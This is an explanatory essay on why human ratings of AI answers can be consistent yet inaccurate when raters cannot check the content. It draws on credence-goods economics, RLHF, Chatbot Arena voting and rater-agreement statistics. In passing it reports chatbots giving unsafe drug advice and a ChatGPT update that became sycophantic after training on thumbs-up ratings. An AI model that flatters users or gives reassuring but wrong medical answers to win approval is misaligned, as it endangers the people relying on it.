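# Reliability of human preference ratings when raters cannot verify the content

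## What it means to rate an answer one cannot check

A preference rating is a person's score for one piece of work, or choice between two, that someone else uses as a measure of quality. Patients rate doctors, drivers rate garages, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users and paid annotators have rated AI systems' answers in enormous numbers. Often the rater can't check what matters most, such as whether a diagnosis was right or a gearbox needed replacing. Economists have studied this problem in repair shops and doctors' surgeries for about fifty years. It is newer for AI answers, and more complicated because developers also use the ratings to train the systems.

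Suppose a man taking lithium for bipolar disorder has a sore back and asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen. The company behind the chatbot is testing two versions, so he sees two answers side by side and chooses between them. According to the first, ibuprofen is fine at the ordinary dose, with food, for a few days. According to the second, ibuprofen can slow the kidneys' removal of lithium, the level in his blood could rise into the toxic range, and he should call his pharmacist before taking any. The second answer is right, but both are fluent and about the same length, and each includes some plausible physiology. He picks the first, perhaps because it spares him a phone call. The company records his choice, but it isn't obvious what that choice measures.

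The man is invented, but chatbots do give answers like the first one. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports a physician-led evaluation of 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe ones from 5% to 13%. Those models are now old, so the rates are probably out of date. Drug interactions are difficult even for specialised systems. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes a psychiatry model, MIND, that generally could not answer questions about them. Its developers thought MIND was right to refer such questions to a clinician, because the answer usually depends on the patient's circumstances.

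### Scores, choices and thumbs

Raters typically score a single answer, choose between two, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a sample five-point scale on which the top mark is for an answer that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful". A rater who can't check the content can judge whether the answer is clear and guess whether it is helpful, but can't tell whether it is correct, and the scale has no option for saying so. Pairwise choices have the same gap. Some interfaces allow a tie, but a tie doesn't quite mean "I can't tell". Others have an even number of steps, eight in an early design at the AI company Anthropic, so the rater has to favor one answer. For training, the developers then reduced the eight steps to a record of which answer won, which made a guess indistinguishable from a firm conviction.

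Companies use these ratings to compare models and to train them. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong in April 2025, describes both uses. To compare models, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their patterns of use. For the April update, OpenAI also used the thumbs data as an additional reward signal in training. Training is the riskier use, because it rewards the model for answers that raters mistakenly rate highly.

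Training of this kind is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They collect people's choices between answers to the same prompt and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people would like any given answer and expresses this as a single number. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. No step in this process checks whether a claim is true, such as whether lithium and ibuprofen are safe to take together, unless a rater happened to look it up.

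Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. He also states the intuition behind the whole method, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This holds for many tasks, but not for the lithium question when the rater knows no pharmacology and could neither write the right answer nor pick it out. For tasks with checkable results, developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the rater's opinion with an automatic check. If anything, this means that a larger share of the questions left to human raters have no answer key.

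### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists classify the qualities of goods by whether and when a buyer can judge them. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restated his 1970 distinction between search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase, and experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, which the buyer can't. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer can't judge even after use. The standard example is a repair where the same expert diagnoses the problem and sells the fix. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, note that the customer can typically tell whether the service was enough to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary.

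A small model from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, makes it clear why experience doesn't help here. A car needs either a major repair or a minor one, and only the mechanic knows which. A sufficient repair is worth *v* to the owner and an insufficient one is worth nothing. Suppose the mechanic charges the major price, *p*. There are three ways this can go with the car running again afterwards:

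- the car needed the major repair and got it;
- the car needed the minor repair and got the major one;
- the car needed the minor repair and got it, and the mechanic billed for the major one.

The owner ends up with *v* − *p* from the honest mechanic and from both cheats, so if he rates the garage by how things turned out for him, all three get the same rating. He can detect only the botched job, a minor repair on a car that needed the major one, because he has paid and the car still doesn't run. A rating based on the outcome therefore reflects some of what the mechanic did, but not all of it.

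Economists use the word "credence" in two senses, which Dulleck and colleagues distinguish. In the sense they adopt, the buyer doesn't know what he needs but does feel the result, as with the car. In the other, the buyer knows what he wants but can't see whether he got it, as with organic food or tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. AI answers can be credence cases in both senses. The man with the sore back doesn't know which advice he needs, while somebody who asks for a summary "based only on the attached report" knows what he wants but may not know whether he received it. The amount can also be hidden, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) extends the idea to the billing of paid language-model services.

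The tuna appears on both lists because a buyer can see its price before buying it and learn its taste by eating it, but never finds out how it was caught. It therefore doesn't fit neatly into either category, experience good or credence good. Nelson wrote of the *qualities* of a brand, but it is easy to slip into classifying whole products, such as clothes or wine. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a review of the field, observed that this difficulty disappears when the terms are applied to attributes instead of goods.

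The qualities of an AI answer can be divided in the same way. The man can see at once that it reads well, and by evening he'll know whether his back feels better, but he may never learn whether the claim about lithium was correct. In what follows, visible quality means the features a rater can judge directly, such as clarity, courtesy, speed and format, and hidden quality means the features the rater can't check. Hidden quality includes credence qualities, which may stay hidden even after he follows the advice, but also qualities he simply can't check yet. If the rating button appears right under the answer, he rates before he has taken anything, so even the usefulness of the advice is hidden from him. Raters also treat visible features as signs of hidden ones, sometimes with little reason. Lambert mentions that users can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, although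 they would all like their answers sooner.

### Three reasons for not checking

Sometimes the rater lacks the knowledge to check an answer. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a Swiss field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. The experimenters could identify these recommendations as unnecessary because they knew the state of the patient's teeth. An ordinary patient can rely only on what the dentist says and the dentist's manner.

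Other raters have the knowledge but lack time or access. A pharmacist with forty seconds per answer will approve errors she would have caught in five minutes. A lawyer may know how to confirm that a cited case exists but have no subscription to the database. The lithium question is partly a problem of access too, because the best advice depends on the man's dose and kidney function, and an expert who sees only the chat doesn't know either. More training would not help these raters, because what they lack is time or documents.

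Sometimes the outcome doesn't show whether the advice was good. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, an economic study of when experts cheat, gives examples in both directions. Brake shoes that a garage replaced too early work just as well as ones it replaced in time, and a patient whose appendix was removed for no reason also feels fine afterwards. Conversely, a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the toothache doesn't prove that the dentist missed something. The man with the sore back may take ibuprofen for two days and notice nothing. He'll conclude that the first answer was good and trust it more next time. To check, he would need to know what would have happened if he had done something else, which nobody can observe for a single case. It is therefore unsurprising that the customer's worry persists after he has paid the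 bill, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) remark in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*.

An expert can judge an answer without seeing its outcome if researchers have tracked outcomes in other cases. The pharmacist doesn't have to wait and see what happens to this man, because she can go by what happened to the many patients researchers did follow. Missing outcomes are a severe obstacle for people who judge by their own results, and for experts in fields where nobody has done the follow-up.

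### Some borderline cases

A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but fairly easy to check. Similarly, finding the two factors of 8,051 with a pencil takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes seconds. A rater therefore need not be as skilled as the author. Whether a rater can tell that a proof is correct still depends on what the rater knows. A student with an afternoon to spare can go through it line by line, but someone without the mathematics can judge only features such as the layout.

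Restaurant hygiene behaves mostly like a credence quality in the "dolphin-friendly" sense, because diners know what they want but can't see whether they got it. Bad kitchens do make people ill, but a diner's own experience is a poor guide. Many dirty kitchens make nobody ill on a given night, and a diner who falls ill two days later has eaten several other meals in between. The main obstacle is access to the kitchen, which an inspector has. If the inspector's grade is posted in the window, diners only have to decide whether to trust the inspector, which is easier than judging the kitchen themselves.

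A rater's ability to judge a translation depends on which language they know. Someone who reads English but not Hungarian can tell whether an English version of a Hungarian contract reads smoothly, but has no direct way of knowing whether it is faithful, so a fluent mistranslation may well beat a stiff, accurate version. Someone who reads only Hungarian can do little more than check whether the names and numbers match. A careful English reader can still find some indirect evidence of accuracy. For example, if clause 4 flatly contradicts clause 9, something has probably gone wrong.

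### Taste and fact

Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results. He contrasts choosing the better poem with answering a question like who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. If the aim is to learn which poem the rater prefers, she is the authority and can hardly be mistaken, although she can be inattentive, and her preferences can change over time or with the way a screen presents the choice. The man has no such authority on lithium and ibuprofen. He can be wrong about the facts even if other people agree with him.

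Raters use the same button to judge matters of taste and matters of fact, and most real answers involve both. How gently to break the news about a drug is largely a matter of taste, and a patient's thumbs-up is good evidence about it, quite possibly better than a pharmacologist's. Whether the drug is dangerous is a matter of fact. One click covers both, and the record doesn't separate them.

Ratings can provide information about quality that raters cannot check only if raters approve of correct and incorrect answers at different rates. Suppose hypothetically that 70% of answers are correct, and that raters give a thumbs-up to 80% of the correct answers and 78% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then high, at about 79%, but a thumbs-up raises the chance that a given answer is correct only from 70% to about 70.5%. If raters approved of 40% of the wrong answers instead, a thumbs-up would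 raise that chance to about 82%. If they approved of wrong answers more often than correct ones, a thumbs-up would lower it.

A difference in approval rates can have two causes. The rater may be able to check a little after all, like the English reader who spots the contradiction. Or the visible features of an answer may correlate with its hidden ones, so that a rater who judges only the surface still favours the better work. The man with the sore back can't check the answer, so his rating is informative only if correct answers about drugs also tend to be the ones laymen like. This kind of correlation exists in some markets for expert services but can't be assumed in any of them.

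## Agreement among raters is not accuracy

Suppose the company shows the two lithium answers to a hundred people instead of one, and 80 of them choose the answer that calls ibuprofen fine. If it asked another hundred, about 80 would probably choose it too. These ratings are highly reliable in the psychometric sense, because they agree with each other and repeat. Validity is how well ratings track the quality somebody wants to measure, and if that quality is accuracy, these ratings have none. A company that sees only the votes could easily mistake their reliability for validity.

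### Shared error and individual error

It helps to write each rating as a sum:

rating = true quality + shared error + individual error

Individual error differs from one rater to the next and comes from things like a misread line or a bad mood. Shared error pushes many raters in the same direction. Here it might come from the appeal of an answer that saves them a phone call. Averaging reduces individual error, because high ratings from people in a good mood offset low ratings from people in a bad one, but it does not reduce shared error.

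Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The average of *n* ratings then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Averaging more raters reduces only the error they don't share. If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.3, averaging ten raters leaves 37% of a single rater's error variance, a hundred leaves about 31%, and a million still leaves 30%. A hundred such raters reduce error variance only slightly more than three raters with independent errors would.

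Measures of consistency count shared error as agreement, so they can't detect it. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that draw, gives a typical calculation: in an existing collection of 11,075 drawings, two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39, but the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84. The second figure is calculated from the first with the Spearman–Brown formula, *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between two single ratings and *n* is the number of ratings averaged.

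Suppose ratings of drug answers also correlate at 0.39, and half of this comes from accuracy and half from a shared liking for reassuring answers that is unrelated to accuracy. Eight raters would still reach a reliability of 0.84. Their average would correlate with accuracy at about 0.65, and adding raters could not raise that above 0.71. If all of the agreement came from the liking for reassurance, the reliability would still be 0.84, but the correlation with accuracy would be zero.

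### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right. The chance of a correct majority then rises toward certainty as voters are added, provided their number stays odd to avoid ties. If raters are each right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If they are each right only 40% of the time, those figures are about 25% and 2%, so adding raters makes the majority less accurate.

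When nobody can check the answer, both premises are doubtful. Independence fails even if the raters never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that secret voting stops one vote from influencing another, but votes still correlate if they have common causes, such as the same evidence or the same way of looking at a problem. All hundred raters read the same two answers, and most know about the same amount of pharmacology.

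Correlation alone, though, only slows the majority's approach to the right answer as raters are added. According to a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on group reliability, a majority keeps a permanent error rate exactly when shared circumstances can push the whole group below chance. The lasting errors therefore come from a failure of competence. People who know nothing about a subject judge by visible features, and they do worse than chance where those features mislead.

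For instance, suppose that on four-fifths of questions the better-looking answer tends to be correct, so each rater is right 70% of the time, and that on the other fifth it tends to be wrong, so each rater is right 30% of the time. A single rater is then right on 62% of all questions. With that figure, Condorcet's formula predicts that the majority of 101 raters will be right more than 99% of the time, but it is right only about 80% of the time, because it gets nearly all of the misleading questions wrong. The correlation between raters' errors is only about 0.11, which most people would consider low. Nobody can tell from the votes which questions are misleading, since a 70–30 split is typical of both kinds.

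This is a version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the tension between independence and competence. Across all questions, people are plausibly right more often than not, but their errors correlate. Their errors are plausibly independent only among questions that share the same circumstances, and in some circumstances people are usually wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly the errors of AI raters correlate. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli treated the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent voters of the same ability. People did better on a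 rough estimate, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones across three datasets. But the answer key was also a human majority, so an error that most annotators shared would have counted as correct. The human figure is therefore probably too high, and could be far too high on questions like the lithium one.

### Leaderboards built from public votes

Public leaderboards rank AI models by majority preference on a very large scale. On Chatbot Arena, probably the best known, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site reveals the names afterwards. To turn the votes into a ranking, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model *i* a score *s*ᵢ and assumes that

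P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of about 0.41 means that the higher-scoring model wins 60% of the time. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that were never paired through the opponents they have in common. The resulting ranking shows whose answers visitors prefer, and accuracy affects it only by influencing how they vote.

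Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how far poor voters can distort such a ranking. They took 55,000 published votes on 64 models, assumed these were sound, and replaced 10% with random votes. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. When 10% of the votes instead went deliberately to a chosen model, each of the three rose at least four places. They also wrote a program that got 100 votes past the live site's bot checks, making every vote a tie to avoid contaminating the data.

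A model can move five places on a small change in score when many models have almost the same score, and the three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the votes. Random votes are also among the less worrying kinds, because they pull every win rate toward 50% without reversing it. With enough votes, the better-liked model still comes out ahead, but it can take a great many. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%, for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. A model that wins 56% of the time needs about 731 votes, and one that wins 53% needs about 2,900. The formula assumes independent votes, which is the best case.

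Extra votes don't help with a shared preference for, say, long answers full of headings and bullet points. For this, leaderboards can adjust for style, as Chatbot Arena's operators began to do in 2024. The adjustment adds terms for visible features to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the logarithm of the odds that *i* beats *j* becomes

*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + β × (difference in length) + similar terms for headings, lists and so on

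The fitting procedure estimates β from the votes, and the adjusted ranking uses only the scores *s*. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If A's answers are one unit longer and β is 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 of the 0.41. The remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

This adjustment removes the average advantage of the measured features. It leaves the influence of a confident tone, flattery or invented detail, unless these correlate with length or formatting. The two lithium answers were about equally long, so adjusting for length would not change the 80–20 vote for the wrong one. The adjustment can also remove too much. If an answer is longer because it includes the warning about the kidneys, some of the warning's effect on the votes is attributed to length. Votes alone can't show whether raters prefer length itself or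 the content that makes answers longer, so somebody has to measure accuracy independently.

### Ratings made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the ratings behind RLHF often don't express any settled view, even a mistaken one. They draw on research about opinion surveys, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse in which many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. People who have no opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

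Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, by comparing cases where one annotator had rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in a fifth of the PRISM pairs and more than a third of the PluriHarms pairs. One annotator gave the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the AI offers to help, ratings of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harmfulness of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Of 44 large discrepancies on identical PRISM items, the researchers classified 25 as ratings with no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences the annotator had constructed on the spot. An annotator might, for instance, see an evasive answer as balanced in one rating and as a dodge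 in another.

Averaging would cancel out purely random inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency in the PluriHarms ratings is systematic. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated the prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. It is unclear how much of this pattern is real, because annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. The reversals show that a majority label can depend heavily on which annotators it includes, but they don't show that the remaining annotators were right.

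Inattention doesn't seem to explain these inconsistencies, because the paper finds them even among annotators who pass attention checks. The authors acknowledge that many ratings probably do reflect stable preferences, especially where one answer is clearly better. Most of their evidence concerns harm and values rather than facts, but the man with the sore back is in a similar position, because he has no opinion about how the kidneys handle lithium until he is asked to choose between two answers. Consistency checks also can't catch a rater who is steadily wrong, so he would pass them all if he always preferred the answer that lets him take the pill.

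### How many raters an item needs

Recent work on the number of raters is mostly about consistency. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated evaluations from real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and similar qualities to see when a second team would reach the same conclusion about which of two models is better. This often took more than ten raters per item, rather than the usual one to five. Around 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if evaluators used more items when comparing a model with the majority label, and more raters per item when trying to capture the range of opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues, in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten responses per item aren't enough for many common metrics.

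The best number of raters per item also depends on how one models the raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) takes into account that the same person tends to be lenient or strict across many items. On one dataset of chatbot conversations, this raised the best number from 40 to 100 for one metric. A hundred laypeople per item might well make a comparison of two medical chatbots repeatable, but it would still measure only which chatbot laypeople prefer.

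### More than one defensible rating

A reasonable objection to treating disagreement as error, as the argument has so far, is that some items have more than one defensible rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. For example, whether a comment is toxic can depend on context the rater doesn't have or on a definition the instructions leave vague. If a rater thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable but has to choose one, nobody can tell that from the recorded choices.

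Researchers have proposed asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable, instead of making them pick one (forced choice). They compared the two methods on 11 rating tasks, using each to choose which AI model should stand in for human raters. In the worst case, the model that looked best under forced choice performed 30% worse than the one favored by the fuller ratings. On a toxicity task, the best of eight models ranked seventh under forced choice.

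The objection seems right for questions like toxicity or helpfulness, and if so, "true quality" in the sum above is not a single number for them. It is much weaker for the lithium question, which is a matter of fact. The proposed remedy, asking raters to mark every reasonable option, also fails to separate ignorance from equal quality. A layman who can't tell which answer is right might well mark both, as might someone rating two equally good poems, and the record would be the same. A separate option for "I can't tell" would help, at least with raters who know that they can't.

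### Asking raters about each other

Economists and psychologists have designed several methods for getting information from people when nobody has an answer key. All of them compare raters' reports with each other, but in more sophisticated ways than a majority vote.

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays a rater according to how well her rating predicts another rater's report on the same item. If people who read an answer carefully tend to form related impressions, a rater earns more by being careful and honest, provided the other raters are too. That condition is a serious weakness, because raters could all favor the longer answer instead. Length takes a second to judge and might predict the others' ratings better than an assessment of the pharmacology would, so peer prediction can also reward raters for using the same shortcut.

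In the Bayesian truth serum, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. People are paid for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The second payment encourages honesty because people who hold a view generally think it is more common than other people do, so an honest rater can expect her answer to be more common than the group predicted. This reasoning requires a large group whose members start from similar background beliefs. Even then, the method only encourages raters to give their honest opinions, which may be wrong.

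The "surprisingly popular" rule, from later work by Prelec and colleagues, uses the same two questions to select the answer that more people gave than the group predicted. Suppose a hundred people answer whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium. Seventy say yes, and on average they predict that 90% will say yes. Thirty know about the interaction and say no, but they predict that 80% will say yes because they know most people haven't heard of it. The average prediction is 87% yes and 13% no, while the actual vote is 70% yes and 30% no. The rule selects "no" because more people chose it than predicted. Under the truth serum, "no" would also have earned the higher payment for beating the prediction.

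This rule can recover knowledge that only a minority holds, as long as the minority knows fairly well what everyone else thinks, but it can't distinguish knowledge from rumor. Suppose the question is about paracetamol, which doctors generally consider the safer painkiller for people on lithium, and thirty people have picked up a false warning that they know isn't widespread. The numbers could be the same, and the rule would select the false warning.

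None of these methods can produce knowledge that no rater has. If none of the hundred raters has heard of the interaction, their answers are guesses about ibuprofen and their predictions are guesses about other people's guesses. The rule may still select an answer, but it would be no more trustworthy than the vote. Replacing the laymen with pharmacists would solve the problem for lithium and ibuprofen, but not for an interaction that nobody has studied.

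## When visible quality predicts hidden quality

A rater who judges only how an answer looks can still favor the correct one if visible and hidden quality are correlated. The stronger the correlation, the better the rater's choice predicts which answer is correct.

### The correlation condition

This condition has an exact form when visible and hidden quality are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. Let *r* be the correlation between them. If a rater sees two outputs drawn at random and picks the better-looking one, the probability that it is truly better is

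1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The rater picks the better answer about 70% of the time when *r* = 0.6, about 60% when *r* = 0.3, and 50% when *r* = 0. When *r* = −0.3, the figure is about 40%, so the rater would do better to pick the answer that looks worse.

The formula can be derived geometrically. Let *x* be the difference between the two outputs in visible quality, scaled to have a variance of 1. On the same scale, the difference in hidden quality is *rx* + √(1 − *r*²)*z*, where *z* is an independent normal variable representing the part that visible quality doesn't predict. The points (*x*, *z*) scatter evenly in all directions around the origin. The points where both differences are positive fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*), and the points where both are negative fill an equal wedge on the opposite side. Dividing the sum of the two angles by 2π gives the formula. Psychologists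 use conversions of this kind to explain results to people with no training in statistics. *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (Dunlap, 1994) extended the idea from differences between groups to correlations.

The 70% figure is an average over all possible pairs, and accuracy is much lower for close pairs. With *r* = 0.6, an output that looks better by only a fifth of a standard deviation is truly better about 54% of the time. Adding raters removes only individual error. If one person's impression of visible quality correlates at 0.7 with the consensus, its correlation with hidden quality is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and that person is right about 64% of the time. A large crowd is right about 70% of the time, and adding more raters doesn't improve on that.

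Real correlations can be lower than 0.6 even for ordinary products. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon ratings of 1,272 products with test scores from *Consumer Reports*. The better-rated of two products performed better in the tests only 57% of the time, according to CU Boulder (2016), the lead author's university. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Winer and Fader (2016) replied in *Objective vs. Online Ratings* that a low correlation was unsurprising on statistical grounds. The correlation is probably low partly because of noise, since many of the averages came from too few ratings. Still, these buyers had at least used the product, so ratings of a repair or a diagnosis might predict quality less well.

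### Computer repairs in Berlin

The best evidence that ratings can track something customers can't check comes from German computer repair shops. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) took identical working laptops and pulled the memory modules slightly out of their slots. A laptop in this state beeps and shows a black screen instead of starting. A repairer who opens the case sees the problem at once and can fix it without spare parts by pushing the modules back in. Undercover shoppers visited all 58 Berlin shops on the researchers' list that had at least three reviews on Yelp and Google. At each shop, they said they had dropped the laptop and asked for a repair.

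Every shop fixed the laptop. The 29 shops with below-median ratings charged €59.52 on average, and the 29 with above-median ratings charged €43.48. If ratings were unrelated to prices, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about one time in twenty (one-sided *p* = 0.05). A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction from an earlier round in other cities, but the evidence is not overwhelming. With 58 shops, that *p*-value implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 between good ratings and low prices. By the formula, the better-rated of two shops would be cheaper a little under 60% of the time. This estimate is rough because repair prices don't follow a bell curve.

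Star ratings depended heavily on how customers felt about the staff. Two research assistants each coded about 3,000 reviews for comments on friendliness, price, competence, promptness and whether the repair worked. Comments on friendliness accounted for about a third of the explained variation in stars, and comments on the success of the repair for slightly less. Comments on price accounted for 13% by one assistant's coding and 24% by the other's. Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that shops with better ratings for things customers can judge also cheat less on things they can't.

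Another possible explanation is that customers give a cheap shop more stars simply because it was cheap. They can see the price, even though they don't know whether it was justified. *Harvesting Ratings*, a theoretical paper on online marketplaces, builds on this tendency to rate good value highly and shows how firms could exploit it with temporary price cuts. In that case, the ratings would partly reflect the low price, and friendliness wouldn't have to be a sign of honesty to explain them.

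The earlier round provides some evidence against this explanation. In some visits, the shopper's email either wrongly suggested a faulty main board, which would cost more to fix than the real fault, or set a price limit of €200, which would fit a main board repair. Neither message made the job harder, and 26 of 30 repairers in a later survey said that a wrong guess would certainly or probably not lengthen it. Yet average prices roughly doubled from €38, and poorly rated shops took the most advantage. A shop that was merely expensive would have had no reason to charge these customers more than others.

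Yelp's software separates reviews it recommends from those it classifies as less reliable, and it recommended only 23% of the reviews of these shops. Shops with twice as many recommended positive reviews charged about €12 less, while shops with twice as many positive reviews that Yelp did not recommend charged about €10 more. Fake or commissioned reviews are a plausible explanation, although nobody verified which reviews were fake. The regression estimates nine effects from 58 shops, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

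The Berlin experiment measured overcharging on an easy fault, so it couldn't show which shops were good at difficult repairs. Kerschbamer and colleagues describe a related German experiment with a harder fault, in which shops fixed only 75% of the computers. That study tested the effect of mentioning a second opinion, so it doesn't show whether ratings would have identified the competent shops. The missing evidence on competence matters for AI answers because the usual worry is that they are wrong. The chatbot answer approving of ibuprofen resembles a misdiagnosis of a hard fault more than an inflated bill for an easy one.

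### Repeat custom

Schneider (2012) got a less encouraging result with cars. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) describes his study, in which he planted defects in a car and took it to garages undercover. On some visits he gave a nearby home address and said he was looking for an ongoing relationship with a garage. On others he said he was about to move away. A mechanic who cares about future business should treat the local customer better. Schneider found widespread unnecessary and insufficient repairs, and no evidence that the prospect of repeat business reduced either.

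This is consistent with the Berlin result, because Schneider varied what a mechanic stood to gain from honesty, while Kerschbamer and colleagues compared shops that already had different records. If some mechanics are more honest than others, ratings can help customers find them even if the hope of future business makes nobody more honest. The mechanics in Schneider's study may also have doubted that a stranger would come back as promised. In tests of German garages by the country's automobile association, Rasch and Waibel found some sign that reputation matters, since a low concern for reputation went with a stronger incentive to overcharge.

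Repeat business can also reward inaccurate work. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that California motorists were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emission inspection firm where they had passed than to one where they had failed. Motorists generally want the certificate, so an inspector who correctly fails a car that pollutes too much loses business. If motorists rated inspectors on the same basis, lenient inspectors would get the best ratings, and ratings could correlate negatively with accuracy.

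Mir Djawadi, Fahr and colleagues (2018), in *Maintaining vs. milking good reputation when customer feedback is inaccurate*, worked out how accurate ratings must be before good service pays. In their model, a seller's price depends on his last three ratings. Let α be the chance of a positive rating after good service and β the chance after bad service. With the numbers from their experiment, a positive rating instead of a negative one raises the price by 10 units on each of the next three sales, so it is worth about 30. Good service costs 15 more to provide than bad service. It therefore pays if

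30(α − β) ≥ 15

which means that good service must raise the chance of a positive rating by at least 50 percentage points. When customers approved of good service 95% of the time and bad service 30% of the time, good service was the more profitable choice. When they approved of good service only 70% of the time, bad service was.

The most a seller in this model would spend on being correct depends on the gap between the approval rates for correct and wrong answers, not on how high the rates are. With the rates from the earlier hypothetical example, 80% and 78%, the seller would spend at most 0.6 units. In the laboratory, people playing the seller chose good service more often when ratings were more accurate. Many also "milked" their reputation by giving bad service while their price was high and good service once it had fallen, which is not the best strategy in the model.

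### What buyers could observe in laboratory markets

In a laboratory, researchers know which treatment each buyer needed and can control what the buyer learns. *The Value of Rating Systems in Credence Goods Markets* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues, 2025) reports that public five-star ratings significantly improved outcomes in a laboratory market. Ratings were also a good substitute for personal experience with an expert. Having both gave buyers little extra benefit, mainly because either one alone already made the market quite efficient.

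The buyers in this market could observe part of what the experts did. Under the plan Angerer (2023) registered with the same title, students play 16 rounds, and in each round a buyer may choose one of four experts. As in the earlier car-repair model, the buyer doesn't know whether his problem is minor or major. After the treatment, he learns his payoff and can award stars, and from the fifth round everyone sees each expert's average. An insufficient treatment costs him 8 units if the expert charged the high price. He can tell from his payoff that a treatment was insufficient, but not that he was overcharged.

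The plan's primary outcomes are how often experts provide too little treatment and how often they overcharge. Its secondary outcomes include market efficiency and buyers' earnings, the two measures by which Angerer and colleagues found ratings a good substitute for experience. Market efficiency depends on whether buyers trade and whether the treatment solves their problem, not on overcharging, which only moves money from buyer to expert. Greater efficiency therefore shows that ratings help with failures buyers can detect. Buyers' earnings do depend on overcharging, but they also rise when fewer treatments fail, so higher earnings alone don't show that experts overcharged less.

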